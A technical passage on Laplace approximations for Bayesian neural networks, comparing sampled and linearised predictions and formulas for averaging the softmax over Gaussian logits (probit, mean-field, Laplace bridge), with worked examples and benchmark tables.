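For last-layer Laplace, sampling weights and linearising give the same predictive distribution, because the logits are linear in the final layer's weights and the first-order expansion is exact. The earlier layers run once per input, after which one can sample either the final-layer weights or the logits directly. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026) describes the most practical Laplace variants as last-layer ones, so many users do not have to choose between the two methods.

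SWAG normally uses sampling. One could also compute $J \Sigma J^\top$ with SWAG's covariance, but there is less reason to. SWAG's covariance comes from weights that the real network passed through during training, and it involves neither the GGN nor any other linearisation. It also has little variance in the directions that SGD hardly explores, which cause much of the trouble when sampling from a Laplace posterior, as described below.

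### Predicting with the model that the curvature describes

Immer and colleagues argue that if a Gaussian over the weights is built from the GGN, predictions should use the linearised network. The GGN is the exact curvature of that network, so the Gaussian approximates the linearised network's posterior. Putting weights sampled from it into the original network therefore mixes two different models.

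Two groups used linearised predictions for regression in 2019. Immer and colleagues later extended them to classification and gave this argument. But consistency alone doesn't guarantee good predictions, because the linearised network might approximate the real one poorly.

A network with only two weights, a slope $w$ and a shift $b$, illustrates the problem. Its single logit is $5\tanh(wx + b)$, and both weights have a standard normal prior. The training inputs are $-6$, $-4$ and $-2$ in class 0, and 2, 4 and 6 in class 1.

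Only a positive slope fits these labels. Immer and colleagues drew 100,000 samples from the true posterior with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo, and none had a negative slope. The Laplace Gaussian is symmetric around the MAP estimate and can't cut off at zero. The MAP slope is about 0.41 and the Gaussian's standard deviation is about 0.58, so roughly 24% of its draws have a negative slope.

If a draw has a slope of $-0.41$ and no shift, the real network is a mirror image of the trained one and gets all six training labels wrong. The table shows the probability of class 1, the correct class, at three positive inputs.

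| Input | Trained network | Real network at the draw | Linearised network at the draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x = 2$ | 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.26 |
| $x = 3$ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.67 |
| $x = 6$ | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The linearised network is also wrong at $x = 2$, but much less confidently. At $x = 6$ its output hardly changes, because the tanh is nearly flat there, so the trained network's output barely depends on the slope. Averaged over all draws, the linearised predictions came close to the true posterior's, while the sampled ones underfitted, failing to reproduce even the training labels with reasonable confidence.

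Immer and colleagues' own example only partly supports their conclusion that the underfitting comes from the mismatched prediction step and not from the Gaussian. A Laplace approximation built from the exact Hessian also put mass on negative slopes and underfitted when they sampled from it. Using the GGN instead made the Gaussian wider and the underfitting worse. In this example, the Gaussian is a bad approximation to the real network's posterior, but the linearised network is less sensitive to the error.

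### The same Gaussian on CIFAR-10

In a larger test, Immer and colleagues trained a small network with nine convolutional blocks on CIFAR-10 and fitted a Gaussian with KFAC curvature. The AUROC column shows how well the entropy of the predictions separated CIFAR-10 images from images of house numbers.

| Prediction | Accuracy | NLL | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAP estimate | 80.92% | 0.605 | 0.066 | 0.792 |
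| Sampled | 21.74% | 2.114 | 0.095 | 0.689 |
| Sampled, with damping | 80.78% | 0.588 | 0.052 | 0.783 |
| Linearised | 81.37% | 0.601 | 0.084 | 0.843 |

An NLL of 2.114 is close to 2.303, the score of a classifier that gives every class a probability of 0.1. The sampled predictive's ECE is reasonably good only because its confidence was nearly as low as its accuracy.

Linearising fixed the problem but didn't improve much on the MAP estimate. The NLL was about the same, the ECE was slightly worse, and only the detection of house numbers clearly improved.

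The size of the failure depends on the network. With a different CIFAR-10 network, with three convolutional and three fully connected layers, sampling reduced accuracy only from 77.4% to 72.5%, although it nearly doubled the NLL. KFAC's errors can't fully explain the failure either, because Immer and colleagues used the full covariance matrix on eight small tabular datasets, and the sampled predictive still had a higher NLL than the linearised one on all eight. On one of them, a set of handwritten digits, the linearised predictive still had a much higher NLL than the MAP estimate, at 0.250 against 0.094.

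The sampled accuracy of 21.74% also reflects how the prior precision was tuned. Immer and colleagues tried several values and picked the best for each method on validation data, but they used each value both to train the network and to form the Gaussian. Raising the precision only after training could bring the sampled accuracy back to around 81%, since a narrow enough Gaussian reproduces the trained network, but it would also leave little uncertainty in the predictions.

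### How damping hid the problem

Ritter, Botev and Barber sampled from a KFAC Laplace posterior in 2018 without such a collapse. Immer and colleagues attribute the difference to damping, a workaround that adds the square root of the prior precision to each KFAC factor and so shrinks the covariance.

The shrinkage can be large in directions that the data don't constrain. Suppose the two factors have eigenvalues of 100 and 0 in some direction, and the prior precision is 1. The correct posterior precision is $100 \times 0 + 1 = 1$, the same as the prior precision. With damping it becomes $(100 + 1)(0 + 1) = 101$, so the variance falls from 1 to about 0.01. The sampled weights then stay close to the trained ones in a direction where the Gaussian should be widest.

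In the CIFAR-10 table, damping restored the accuracy and gave a better NLL and ECE than linearising, which favours sampling with the original network over linearising it. But damping is hard to rely on, because the amount of shrinkage depends on how the factors' eigenvalues combine with the prior precision and is not chosen directly. On Fashion-MNIST with a fully connected network, damped sampling reached only 83.3% accuracy, compared with 88.1% for the MAP estimate and 88.6% for the linearised predictive.

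### Weight changes that only the real network notices

The consistency argument explains why linearising is legitimate, but it doesn't explain why sampling fails so badly in large networks. Roy, Miani and colleagues (2024), in *Reparameterization invariance in approximate Bayesian inference*, offer a geometric explanation. They split each draw from the Gaussian into two parts:

$$\theta = \hat\theta + \theta_{\text{im}} + \theta_{\text{ker}}$$

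The first part, $\theta_{\text{im}}$, lies in the directions where the GGN has positive curvature (its image). The second, $\theta_{\text{ker}}$, lies in the free directions, where the curvature is zero (its kernel). Moving along a free direction doesn't change the linearised network's predictions on the training data, so the variance the prior leaves in these directions doesn't affect the linearised predictive on that data. The real network's predictions do change, because they are constant along curved paths through weight space, while the Gaussian spreads along straight lines.

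The two-weight model from the discussion of prior precision shows the effect. Without its ReLU, the model is $f(x) = acx$. Suppose its trained weights are $a = c = 1$. The function stays the same along the curve $ac = 1$, which includes $a = 2$, $c = 0.5$. At the trained weights, the free direction is along the tangent to this curve, where $a = 1 + t$ and $c = 1 - t$. Along the tangent, $ac = 1 - t^2$, so the actual function changes.

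With a prior precision of 1, the variance along the free direction is 1. If the data add a curvature of 99 along the other direction, the variance there is 1/(1 + 99) = 0.01.

| | Mean slope of $f$ | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Linearised | 1 | 0.14 |
| Sampled | 0.505 | 0.72 |

On average, the sampled networks have about half the trained slope, although the data determine the slope quite precisely. Almost all of this reduction comes from the free direction. A ResNet-18 has more than ten million free directions, and the small second-order changes from them add up.

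Roy and colleagues tested this explanation by adding training data while keeping the number of weights fixed, which leaves fewer directions in weight space unconstrained. Sampled Laplace then underfitted less. This result agrees with their explanation but doesn't isolate the cause, since more data also narrow the Gaussian in every other direction.

Sampling fails because the Gaussian extends well beyond the region where the network is close to linear in its weights. It extends furthest along free directions, but these can't be the only cause. Sampling also fails for the tanh network, which has two weights and six training points, and whose GGN has positive curvature in both directions.

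Roy and colleagues also show that one can avoid underfitting without linearising the predictions. Their method, Laplace diffusion, takes many small random steps from the trained weights instead of one large one. Each step moves only in directions that change the training predictions. The method recomputes those directions after every step, so the path can bend as they change. Linearised Laplace corresponds to taking a single step. The predictions come from the real network, using the weights at the end of each path.

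| | MNIST accuracy | CIFAR-10 accuracy | CIFAR-10 NLL | AUROC, CIFAR-10 against house numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled Laplace | 14.6% | 71.7% | 0.997 | 0.599 |
| Linearised Laplace | 92.6% | 86.3% | 0.614 | 0.854 |
| Laplace diffusion | 98.7% | 90.5% | 0.345 | 0.862 |

The networks were small, with 44,000 weights for MNIST and 270,000 for CIFAR-10. Sampled Laplace did comparatively well on CIFAR-10 because Roy and colleagues had to raise the prior precision to get meaningful samples. They note that raising it shrinks the predictive uncertainty to almost zero.

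Diffusion's lead over linearising may be partly due to the prior precision, which was the same for all three methods. Linearised Laplace reached only 92.6% accuracy on MNIST, while Immer and colleagues got 99.4% with it, using a different convolutional network and a tuned precision. Diffusion also takes several times as long as ordinary sampling. It uses the GGN itself, and it isn't clear that it would still follow the right curves with a diagonal or KFAC approximation.

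### What linearising gives up

The linearised network can produce outputs that the real one can't. In the tanh example, the real logit lies between $-5$ and 5. At $x = 0$ the linearised logit is $5b$, and a draw with $b$ two standard deviations above its mean gives 8.3, where the real network gives 4.6. The mean of the linearised logits always equals the MAP output. Linearising can't represent a true posterior that is lopsided or contains two groups of networks that disagree about an image.

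Storing the Jacobian $J$ of the logits with respect to the weights takes a lot of memory. For a ResNet-18 with ten classes, it has about 112 million entries per image, or 450 megabytes at four bytes each. With 1,000 classes it would take up about 45 gigabytes. For a single draw of the weights, automatic differentiation can compute the product $J(\theta - \hat\theta)$ without storing $J$, with about as much computation as a few runs of the network. Linearising evaluates everything at the trained weights, so the stored batch-normalisation statistics remain valid and don't have to be recomputed, as they do when sampling.

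Recent comparisons have given conflicting results. Saiapin and Batselier (2026), in *Laplace Approximation for Bayesian Tensor Network Kernel Machines*, found that linearised predictions had a consistently lower NLL than sampled ones on four regression datasets. Their models aren't neural networks, but they multiply weights together as $acx$ does, so one would expect the same problem. Removing low-curvature directions from the Gaussian generally improved even the linearised predictions.

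*Tubular Low-Rank Laplace Approximations for Bayesian Neural Networks* (David, 2025) got good results without linearising the network. The method varies the weights only along a small number of high-curvature directions and recomputes the batch-normalisation statistics for each draw. The full version also samples around several points on a path through weight space, but on CIFAR-100 a version centred on the trained weights gave most of the improvement.

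On CIFAR-100, the full method had a lower NLL and better calibration than both last-layer Laplace and a linearised Laplace approximation of the same rank. Its ECE was 0.013, against 0.096 for the MAP estimate and 0.028 for temperature scaling, which divides all logits by one constant fitted on validation data. On ImageNet, temperature scaling had a better NLL and ECE than the full method.

These results fit Roy and colleagues' account, because the method avoids the free directions almost entirely. They are weaker evidence about the Laplace posterior itself, because David multiplies the spread by a factor tuned on validation data, and replacing the high-curvature directions with random ones gave a slightly lower NLL, though a worse ECE.

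The experiments suggest that the choice between the real network and its linearisation depends on how widely the Gaussian spreads. Predictions need to be linearised when the Gaussian covers all the weights and keeps the prior's full width in the free directions. The real network can do as well as the linearised one, or better, if the Gaussian is narrow, covers only a few directions, or follows the curvature as the diffusion does.

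### The Gaussian-process view

The linearised predictive can also be computed without a covariance matrix over the weights. A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of inputs are jointly Gaussian. A linearised network with a Gaussian prior on its weights is exactly that, since its logits are linear in Gaussian variables. The prior covariance between the logits at two inputs, known as the kernel, is

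$$k(x, x') = \frac{1}{\tau}\, J(x)\, J(x')^\top$$

where $\tau$ is the prior precision. Two inputs have a large covariance if changing the weights affects their logits in similar ways. For a network with one logit, the Laplace posterior variance at a test input $x_*$ is

$$\sigma_*^2 = k_{**} - k_{*N}\left(K_{NN} + \Lambda^{-1}\right)^{-1} k_{N*}$$

Here $k_{**}$ is the prior variance at the test input, $k_{*N}$ contains the covariances between the test input and the $N$ training inputs, and $K_{NN}$ contains the covariances among the training inputs. $\Lambda$ is diagonal, with the entry $p_n(1 - p_n)$ for training example $n$. With full matrices, the formula equals $J \Sigma J^\top$.

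Suppose there is one training example, and the logit has a prior variance of 4 at both the training input and the test input, with a covariance of 3 between them. If the network gives the training label a probability of 0.5, then $1/\Lambda$ is 4 and the posterior variance at the test input is $4 - 9/(4 + 4) = 2.875$. If it gives the label a probability of 0.99, then $1/\Lambda$ is about 101 and the variance falls only to 3.91. With a covariance of zero, the variance would stay at 4. The variance is therefore low for inputs whose logits respond to the weights in the same way as those of many training inputs, especially training inputs whose labels the network gave probabilities near 0.5.

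In practice, the two versions differ in the size of the matrix they need, which has a row for every weight in the weight-space version and a row for every training example in the Gaussian-process version. For a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the weight-space matrix has 125 trillion entries and the Gaussian-process matrix has 2.5 billion per class. That is still a lot, so Immer and colleagues treated the classes as independent and kept only 3,200 training images. Even 50 images were enough to improve on the MAP estimate.

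On the nine-block CIFAR-10 network, this version had an accuracy of 81.01%, an NLL of 0.555, an ECE of 0.017 and an AUROC of 0.820. It beat damped sampling on all four measures and was clearly worse than the linearised KFAC version only on AUROC. Immer and colleagues attribute the better calibration to the covariance, which KFAC no longer distorts. The comparison isn't quite even, because they also made up for the missing images by rescaling the Gaussian process's prior precision after training, using a factor chosen on validation data.

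## From logits to class probabilities

Linearising the network gives a Gaussian over the logits of each input. Write $m_c$ for the mean of class $c$'s logit, $v_c$ for its variance, and $\Omega$ for the full covariance matrix, which also contains the covariances between classes. The predictive probability of class $c$ is the average of its softmax output over this Gaussian:

$$\mathbb{E}[p_c] = \int \mathrm{softmax}_c(z)\; \mathcal{N}(z;\, m, \Omega)\, dz$$

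The integral has no closed form, so one has to average over random draws or use an approximate formula. These formulas can disagree badly, and some give the wrong class the highest probability.

### The logistic-normal distribution

When the logits are Gaussian, the class probabilities follow what statisticians call a logistic-normal distribution. With two classes, the softmax reduces to the sigmoid of the difference $z$ between the two logits. If $z$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, the density of the probability $p$ is

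$$\frac{1}{p(1-p)}\; \mathcal{N}\!\left(\log\frac{p}{1-p};\; m, v\right)$$

The factor in front accounts for the sigmoid squeezing large logits into a narrow range of probabilities. A similar density exists for any number of classes, but Mucsányi and colleagues see little practical use for it because even its mean can't be computed analytically.

The one-weight model from earlier has a Laplace posterior with mean 0.897 and variance 0.327. At the input $x = 5$, the logit $5w$ has mean 4.49 and variance $25 \times 0.327 = 8.18$. The MAP estimate gives the positive label a probability of 0.989, which is also the median of the logistic-normal distribution because the sigmoid preserves order. But about 6% of the posterior lies on negative weights, which give the positive label a probability below 0.5. These weights lower the mean probability to 0.908, computed by numerical integration.

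SWAG normally averages the class probabilities of its sampled networks, without forming a Gaussian over logits. This needs no approximate formula, but the average is noisy with few networks. If a class's probability has a standard deviation of 0.2 across sampled networks, the average over 30 networks has a standard error of about 0.04.

### Two classes: the probit approximation

For two classes there is a simple and fairly accurate formula:

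$$\mathbb{E}[\sigma(z)] \approx \sigma\!\left(\frac{m}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8} v}}\right)$$

Rodemann and colleagues trace it to work by Spiegelhalter and Lauritzen in 1990, and MacKay applied it to neural networks two years later. The derivation has three steps:

1. Replace the sigmoid with $\Phi(\lambda z)$, where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution function (CDF) of a standard normal variable. With $\lambda = \sqrt{\pi/8}$, both curves have a slope of 1/4 at zero.
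2. Take the average of $\Phi(\lambda z)$, which is exact. $\Phi(\lambda z)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable $\varepsilon$ falls below $\lambda z$. Since $\varepsilon - \lambda z$ is also Gaussian, the average is $\Phi\big(m / \sqrt{8/\pi + v}\big)$.
3. Replace $\Phi$ with the sigmoid again, using the same matching of slopes.

At $x = 5$ in the example, dividing by the square root, 2.05, shrinks the logit from 4.49 to 2.19 and lowers the probability from 0.989 to 0.899, close to the exact 0.908. Stopping after step 2 would give 0.915, which is slightly closer, but Mucsányi and colleagues report that the third step usually helps, perhaps because the sigmoid has heavier tails than $\Phi$. At $x = 1$, where the training data are, the logit variance is only 0.327 and the probability barely changes, from 0.710 to 0.699.

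The formula never changes the predicted class, because dividing a logit by a positive number doesn't change its sign. The exact average doesn't change the predicted class either, since a Gaussian is symmetric around its mean.

### Averaging over random draws

With more classes, the standard approach is Monte Carlo averaging. One factorises the covariance as $\Omega = LL^\top$, draws vectors $\varepsilon_s$ of independent standard normal numbers, and computes

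$$\mathbb{E}[p] \approx \frac{1}{S}\sum_{s=1}^{S} \mathrm{softmax}(m + L\varepsilon_s)$$

This estimate is unbiased and uses all the covariances. Its error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws, so halving the error takes four times as many draws.

Factorising the logit covariance takes on the order of $C^3$ operations for $C$ classes, and each draw takes another $C^2$. In *Fixing Overconfidence in Dynamic Neural Networks*, Meronen, Trapp and colleagues (2023) avoided most of this work for last-layer Laplace with KFAC. The logit covariance is then a fixed matrix multiplied by a number that depends on the input, so they could factorise the matrix and generate the correlated noise once, before any test inputs, and only rescale the noise for each input. By their operation counts, with 50 draws, 1,000 classes and 512 features, this would reduce the operations per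 input from about 436 million to 0.63 million.

Published timings differ on whether sampling logits is slow enough to matter. In *Fast Predictive Uncertainty for Classification with Bayesian Deep Networks* (Hobbhahn, Kristiadi and Hennig, 2020), a ResNet-18 took 0.30 seconds to run on the CIFAR-10 test set, and averaging over 1,000 draws took another 4.7 seconds. Mucsányi and colleagues found a much smaller overhead. Taking 1,000 draws used 7% to 12% of total prediction time on a ten-class ResNet-26 and 6% to 8% on a 1,000-class ResNet-50. With 100 draws and large batches, the ResNet-50 figure was about 1%. They left out covariances between logits, which makes each draw faster, but with only ten classes that can't explain much of the difference. Hardware and code probably matter more. Avoiding sampling may save little time on a modern GPU, although the saving could still matter on a small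 embedded device.

Rodemann and colleagues wrote in 2026 that no deterministic replacement for sampling had been broadly adopted.

### The extended probit and mean-field formulas

For three classes whose logits are independent, with means $(3, 1, 0)$ and variances $(4, 1, 1)$, the softmax of the means is $(0.84, 0.11, 0.04)$. Numerical integration gives the correct average softmax as about $(0.71, 0.20, 0.09)$.

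The extended probit divides each mean logit by its own factor and then applies the softmax:

$$\mathbb{E}[p] \approx \mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{m_1}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}v_1}}, \dots, \frac{m_C}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}v_C}}\right)$$

In the example, the logits become 1.87, 0.85 and 0, and the probabilities $(0.66, 0.24, 0.10)$.

Lu, Ie and Sha (2020), in *Mean-Field Approximation to Gaussian-Softmax Integral with Application to Uncertainty Estimation*, started from pairs of classes instead. The softmax probability of class $k$ can be written in terms of the sigmoids $\sigma(z_k - z_j)$, one for each rival class $j$. Their mean-field approximation replaces every sigmoid with its average and estimates that average with the two-class probit formula:

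$$\tilde{p}_k = \left(1 + \sum_{j \neq k} \exp\!\left(-\frac{m_k - m_j}{\sqrt{1 + \frac{\pi}{8}s_{kj}}}\right)\right)^{-1}$$

The results may not add up to 1, so the last step divides them by their sum. Ideally, $s_{kj}$ is the variance of the difference $z_k - z_j$, which is $v_k + v_j - 2\Omega_{kj}$. Lu and colleagues also tested replacing this variance with $v_k + v_j$, which ignores the covariance, and with $v_k$ alone.

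| Method | Class 1 | Class 2 | Class 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax of the mean logits | 0.84 | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| Numerical integration | 0.71 | 0.20 | 0.09 |
| Extended probit | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 |
| Mean-field with $v_k$ | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Mean-field with $v_k + v_j$ | 0.67 | 0.21 | 0.11 |

The extended probit looks almost the same as the mean-field formula with $v_k$, and researchers sometimes confuse them. When computing the probability of class $k$, the extended probit divides each logit by its own factor, whereas the mean-field formula divides all the logits by class $k$'s factor. Mucsányi and colleagues write the mean-field approximation in a form that matches the extended probit, so their "mean field" results are probably for the extended probit.

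Lu and colleagues compared their mean-field formulas with sampling on a network trained on MNIST, using last-layer uncertainty. The AUROC for separating MNIST digits from images of letters was 0.935 with 20 draws, 0.956 with 100 and 0.962 with 500. All three mean-field versions reached 0.969. Lu and colleagues took this as a sign that the approximation is high-quality, but the evidence is indirect, because an approximation can score better than the exact average if its errors happen to improve the separation. The version with $v_k$ alone had an ECE of 0.002, compared with 0.005 for the other two versions and for 500 draws. It uses the least information about the Gaussian, so its lower ECE probably doesn't come from computing the average more accurately.

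A SWAG covariance in the $v_k$ formula gave an AUROC of 0.933, almost the same as the 0.934 from the sandwich covariance that theory associates with averaged SGD. The ordinary inverse Hessian gave 0.969.

### The Laplace bridge

The formulas above give only the mean class probabilities. The Laplace bridge instead replaces the whole logistic-normal distribution with a Dirichlet, a standard distribution on the probability simplex. A Dirichlet has one positive parameter $\alpha_c$ per class. The mean probability of class $c$ is $\alpha_c / \alpha_0$, where $\alpha_0$ is the sum of the parameters, and a larger $\alpha_0$ concentrates the distribution more tightly around the mean.

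The derivation runs in the opposite direction, from a Dirichlet to a Gaussian. MacKay noted in 1998 that a Dirichlet written as a density over logits has a single smooth peak, even when its density on the simplex is infinite at the corners. A Laplace approximation at this peak gives a Gaussian with

$$m_c = \log\alpha_c - \frac{1}{C}\sum_j \log\alpha_j, \qquad v_c = \frac{1}{\alpha_c}\left(1 - \frac{2}{C}\right) + \frac{1}{C^2}\sum_j \frac{1}{\alpha_j}$$

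Hobbhahn and colleagues apply the inverse of this map to a neural network's logits:

$$\alpha_c = \frac{1}{v_c}\left(1 - \frac{2}{C} + \frac{e^{m_c}}{C^2}\sum_{j=1}^{C} e^{-m_j}\right)$$

A Gaussian has many more parameters than a Dirichlet, so the inverse has to discard information. This formula ignores all the covariances. *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (2026) uses the same formula and notes this omission.

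For the three-class example, the Dirichlet parameters are 0.87, 0.76 and 0.49, and the mean is $(0.41, 0.36, 0.23)$. This is much further from the correct $(0.71, 0.20, 0.09)$ than the result of any formula in the table. The error arises because the map from Dirichlet to Gaussian gives a class with a large $\alpha_c$ both a high mean logit and a low variance. In the example, the class with the highest mean logit also has the highest variance, and no Dirichlet corresponds to such a Gaussian.

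A related problem is that the variances cancel out of the Dirichlet's mean when they are all equal. As they shrink, the mean should approach the softmax of the logit means, which is $(0.84, 0.11, 0.04)$ in this example, but it stays at $(0.74, 0.16, 0.10)$. The gap can be much larger with many classes. If one logit has a mean of 10 and the other 999 have means of 0, the softmax gives the leading class a probability of 0.96, but the bridge with equal variances gives it 0.02.

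#### Two corrections

Hobbhahn and colleagues recognise that the plain formula has problems and apply two corrections before using it. One correction conditions the Gaussian on the logits summing to zero, because the derivation assumes they do. In the example, this changes the means to $(0.33, 0.33, -0.67)$ and the variances to $(1.33, 0.83, 0.83)$. The bridge then gives $(0.28, 0.45, 0.27)$, which ranks the wrong class first. Conditioning discards draws whose logits don't sum to zero, which changes the distribution of the differences between logits, and the softmax depends only on those differences. Subtracting each draw's average logit from its logits would also make the sum zero but would leave the softmax unchanged. In the example, the bridge would then give $(0.58, 0.25, 0.16)$, which is still inaccurate but keeps the classes in the right order.

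The other correction divides the variances by a constant $c$ and the means by $\sqrt{c}$ to counter overconfidence when the variances are large. Hobbhahn and colleagues found it by experiment and say it has no derivation from first principles. Their text defines $c$ as the mean variance divided by $\sqrt{C/2}$, but their formula uses the sum of the variances instead of the mean, as does Mucsányi and colleagues' version. With $C = 1{,}000$ classes, using the sum makes the logits about 32 times smaller than using the mean would, which severely flattens the probabilities.

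This may explain part of the bridge's poor results in later tests. On CIFAR-10, Mucsányi and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.593 for the bridge, compared with 0.012 for their mean-field formula and 0.010 for 1,000 draws from the same Gaussian. Hobbhahn and colleagues' own results on CIFAR-10 test images show a milder form of the same pattern, with a mean confidence of 0.517 and an NLL of 0.727 for the corrected bridge, compared with 0.869 and 0.237 for the extended probit.

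Hobbhahn and colleagues conclude that the corrected bridge beats the extended probit on most OOD tasks. Most of the measures behind this conclusion, such as mean confidence and NLL on images from outside the training classes, reward low confidence on those images, so a method that is underconfident everywhere will score well. AUROC doesn't have this flaw, and the two methods had nearly the same AUROC for the CIFAR-10 network, at 0.948 and 0.946 with house numbers as the OOD images.

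Weber and colleagues are more favourable to the bridge in *laplax*, writing that it often gives the best-calibrated probabilities when variances are large. This is hard to reconcile with the CIFAR-10 figures unless the scaling explains the difference.

#### What a Dirichlet makes easy

The bridge has the advantage of giving a whole distribution over the class probabilities. In a test with three-class Gaussians, Hobbhahn and colleagues needed between 750 and 10,000 draws before a histogram of samples matched the true distribution as well as the bridge did. Estimating only the mean would take fewer draws.

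Under a Dirichlet, each class's probability follows a Beta distribution, whose quantiles are easy to compute. Hobbhahn and colleagues used these quantiles to decide how many labels to return for an ImageNet photograph. They start with the most probable class and add the next most probable for as long as its interval overlaps with the first one's. For a photograph of a laptop, the list might be "notebook" and "laptop". The most probable class was correct for 74.4% of images, while the lists contained the correct class for more than 85% and had fewer than three labels on average. Longer lists contain the correct label more often, so a fairer test would compare them with softmax lists of the same average length.

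### Noise that all the logits share

Adding the same random number to every logit does not change the softmax. For logit means of $(3, 1, 0)$ and shared noise of variance 10, every draw, and therefore the average, gives $(0.84, 0.11, 0.04)$. But the extended probit uses only each logit's variance, which is 10 for all three, so it divides the logits by 2.22 and gives $(0.60, 0.24, 0.16)$.

The Laplace approximation always produces some noise that shifts every logit equally. Adding the same vector to the final-layer weights of every class changes no prediction on any input, so the GGN has zero curvature in that direction and the posterior keeps the prior variance there. For last-layer Laplace with a feature vector $\phi$ and prior precision $\tau$, the average logit therefore has a variance of $\|\phi\|^2 / (C\tau)$, however much training data there is. This noise adds to the variance of every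 logit, and the extended probit treats it as uncertainty about the class. The effect is largest when there are few classes and the prior precision is low.

Sampling from the full covariance handles shared noise correctly, and so does the mean-field formula that uses the variance of the logit difference, because that variance is zero when all the noise is shared. Methods that keep only the diagonal of $\Omega$ discard the covariances that distinguish shared noise from independent noise. Tuning the prior precision on validation data can partly compensate by narrowing the whole Gaussian, but this also reduces uncertainty that does affect the class.

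### When the most probable class changes

Averaging over the Gaussian can change which of three or more classes is most probable, even if the average is exact. Suppose the first class's logit is known to be 1, and the logits of two other classes are independent Gaussians with mean 0 and variance 100. The softmax of the means gives the first class a probability of 0.58. But in most draws, at least one of the other logits is far above 1, so the exact average is about 0.29 for the first class and 0.35 for each of the others.

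This can't happen if the logits are independent and have equal variances, because the class with the highest mean then also has the highest average probability. The extended probit also preserves the order in this case, since it divides every logit by the same factor.

When the logit variances are unequal, the extended probit can miss a real change in the class probabilities or introduce a false one. In the example with one known logit, it leaves the probabilities at $(0.58, 0.21, 0.21)$, because dividing a mean of zero leaves it at zero. The mean-field formula with $v_k + v_j$ is more accurate, giving $(0.37, 0.32, 0.32)$, but it still assigns the highest probability to the class with the known logit.

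The extended probit can falsely change the predicted class because it depends on the level of the logits as well as on their differences. Adding 10 to every mean in the three-class example, to give $(13, 11, 10)$, leaves the correct probabilities at $(0.71, 0.20, 0.09)$ but changes the extended probit's from $(0.66, 0.24, 0.10)$ to $(0.17, 0.58, 0.25)$. The leading logit has the largest variance, so the formula divides it by the largest factor, which lowers it by a greater amount when the logits are larger.

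A large offset is unlikely in a well-trained network. The cross-entropy doesn't depend on the average logit, so weight decay on the final layer pulls that average to zero. One can also subtract the average first as a precaution. In the example, this gives $(0.72, 0.19, 0.08)$, which happens to be very close to the correct answer.

### Replacing the softmax

Mucsányi and colleagues argue that the softmax causes the difficulty, and that classifiers meant to express uncertainty should use a different output function. The softmax exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of the exponentials. The exponential of a Gaussian logit with mean $m_c$ and variance $v_c$ has the exact mean $\exp(m_c + v_c/2)$, so one possible shortcut is to average each exponential separately and then divide by the sum of the averages.

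This shortcut works badly for the softmax. In the three-class example it gives $(0.96, 0.03, 0.01)$, which is more confident than the softmax of the means. The shortcut is exact only if the sum of exponentials is constant, but exponentials have long upper tails, so their sum varies greatly between draws. In the paper's ImageNet training, the sum grew into the billions.

The remedy is to replace the exponential with a function $\varphi$ whose values lie between 0 and 1, either the sigmoid or the normal CDF $\Phi$:

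$$p_c = \frac{\varphi(z_c)}{\sum_j \varphi(z_j)}, \qquad \mathbb{E}[p_c] \approx \frac{q_c}{\sum_j q_j}, \qquad q_c = \mathbb{E}[\varphi(z_c)]$$

For the normal CDF, $q_c$ is exactly $\Phi\big(m_c / \sqrt{1 + v_c}\big)$. For the sigmoid, it comes from the two-class probit formula. Suppose a sigmoid model has logit means of $(3, -2, -3)$ and variances of $(4, 1, 1)$. The averages $q_c$ are 0.87, 0.16 and 0.07, and dividing them by their sum gives $(0.79, 0.14, 0.07)$. Without the variances, the model would give $(0.85, 0.11, 0.04)$.

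For the sigmoid, Mucsányi and colleagues prove a bound on the Kullback-Leibler divergence between the exact average and the approximate one, if the logit means and variances stay within fixed limits. One part of the bound comes from the probit formula and doesn't grow with the number of classes. The other part is proportional to the variance of the sum of the outputs. The proof doesn't apply to the normal CDF because its tails fall off too fast.

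A test on ImageNet with a small vision transformer compared each approximation with 10,000 draws from the same model. The average divergence was 0.006 for both the normal CDF and the sigmoid, 0.033 for mean field with a softmax, and 1.79 for the Laplace bridge.

#### Matching a Dirichlet

The new output functions also have simple formulas for the average of their squares, exact for the normal CDF and approximate for the sigmoid. Together with the means, these determine a Dirichlet whose mean equals the closed-form prediction. Each class gives its own estimate of the total concentration $\alpha_0$:

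$$\alpha_0 \approx \frac{\bar p_c\,(1 - \bar p_c)}{\mathrm{Var}(p_c)} - 1$$

Here $\bar p_c$ is the mean of $p_c$. The method takes the geometric mean of these estimates. In the sigmoid example, the estimates are about 3.5, 6.3 and 6.2, which gives a concentration of 5.2 and Dirichlet parameters of 4.10, 0.73 and 0.34. An exact Dirichlet would give the same concentration for every class, so the match here is only approximate.

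#### Results on ImageNet

The main experiments used a ResNet-50 with three sources of Gaussian logits. One was last-layer Laplace with KFAC. The others were heteroscedastic classifiers (HET), which learn the logit variances during training, and spectral-normalised Gaussian processes (SNGP), which replace the last layer with an approximate Gaussian process. For Laplace, the closed form was at least as well calibrated as sampling, or nearly so:

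| Output function | ECE, closed form | ECE, 10 draws | ECE, 100 draws | ECE, 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid | 0.0101 | 0.0165 | 0.0153 | 0.0153 |
| Normal CDF | 0.0114 | 0.0112 | 0.0115 | 0.0118 |

The sampling error is small with 1,000 draws, so the sigmoid closed form probably has the lower ECE because its approximation error happens to improve calibration. The normal CDF results are better evidence that the closed form computes the right average.

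For OOD detection, the task was to separate ordinary ImageNet photographs from the same kind of photographs with mild corruptions such as blur. Measures of uncertainty based on the Dirichlet did slightly better than the entropy of the mean prediction or a measure computed from 1,000 draws:

| Model | AUROC, Dirichlet | AUROC, closed-form mean | AUROC, 1,000 draws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sigmoid, Laplace | 0.639 | 0.635 | 0.632 |
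| Normal CDF, HET | 0.635 | 0.628 | 0.628 |
| Normal CDF, Laplace | 0.632 | 0.630 | 0.630 |

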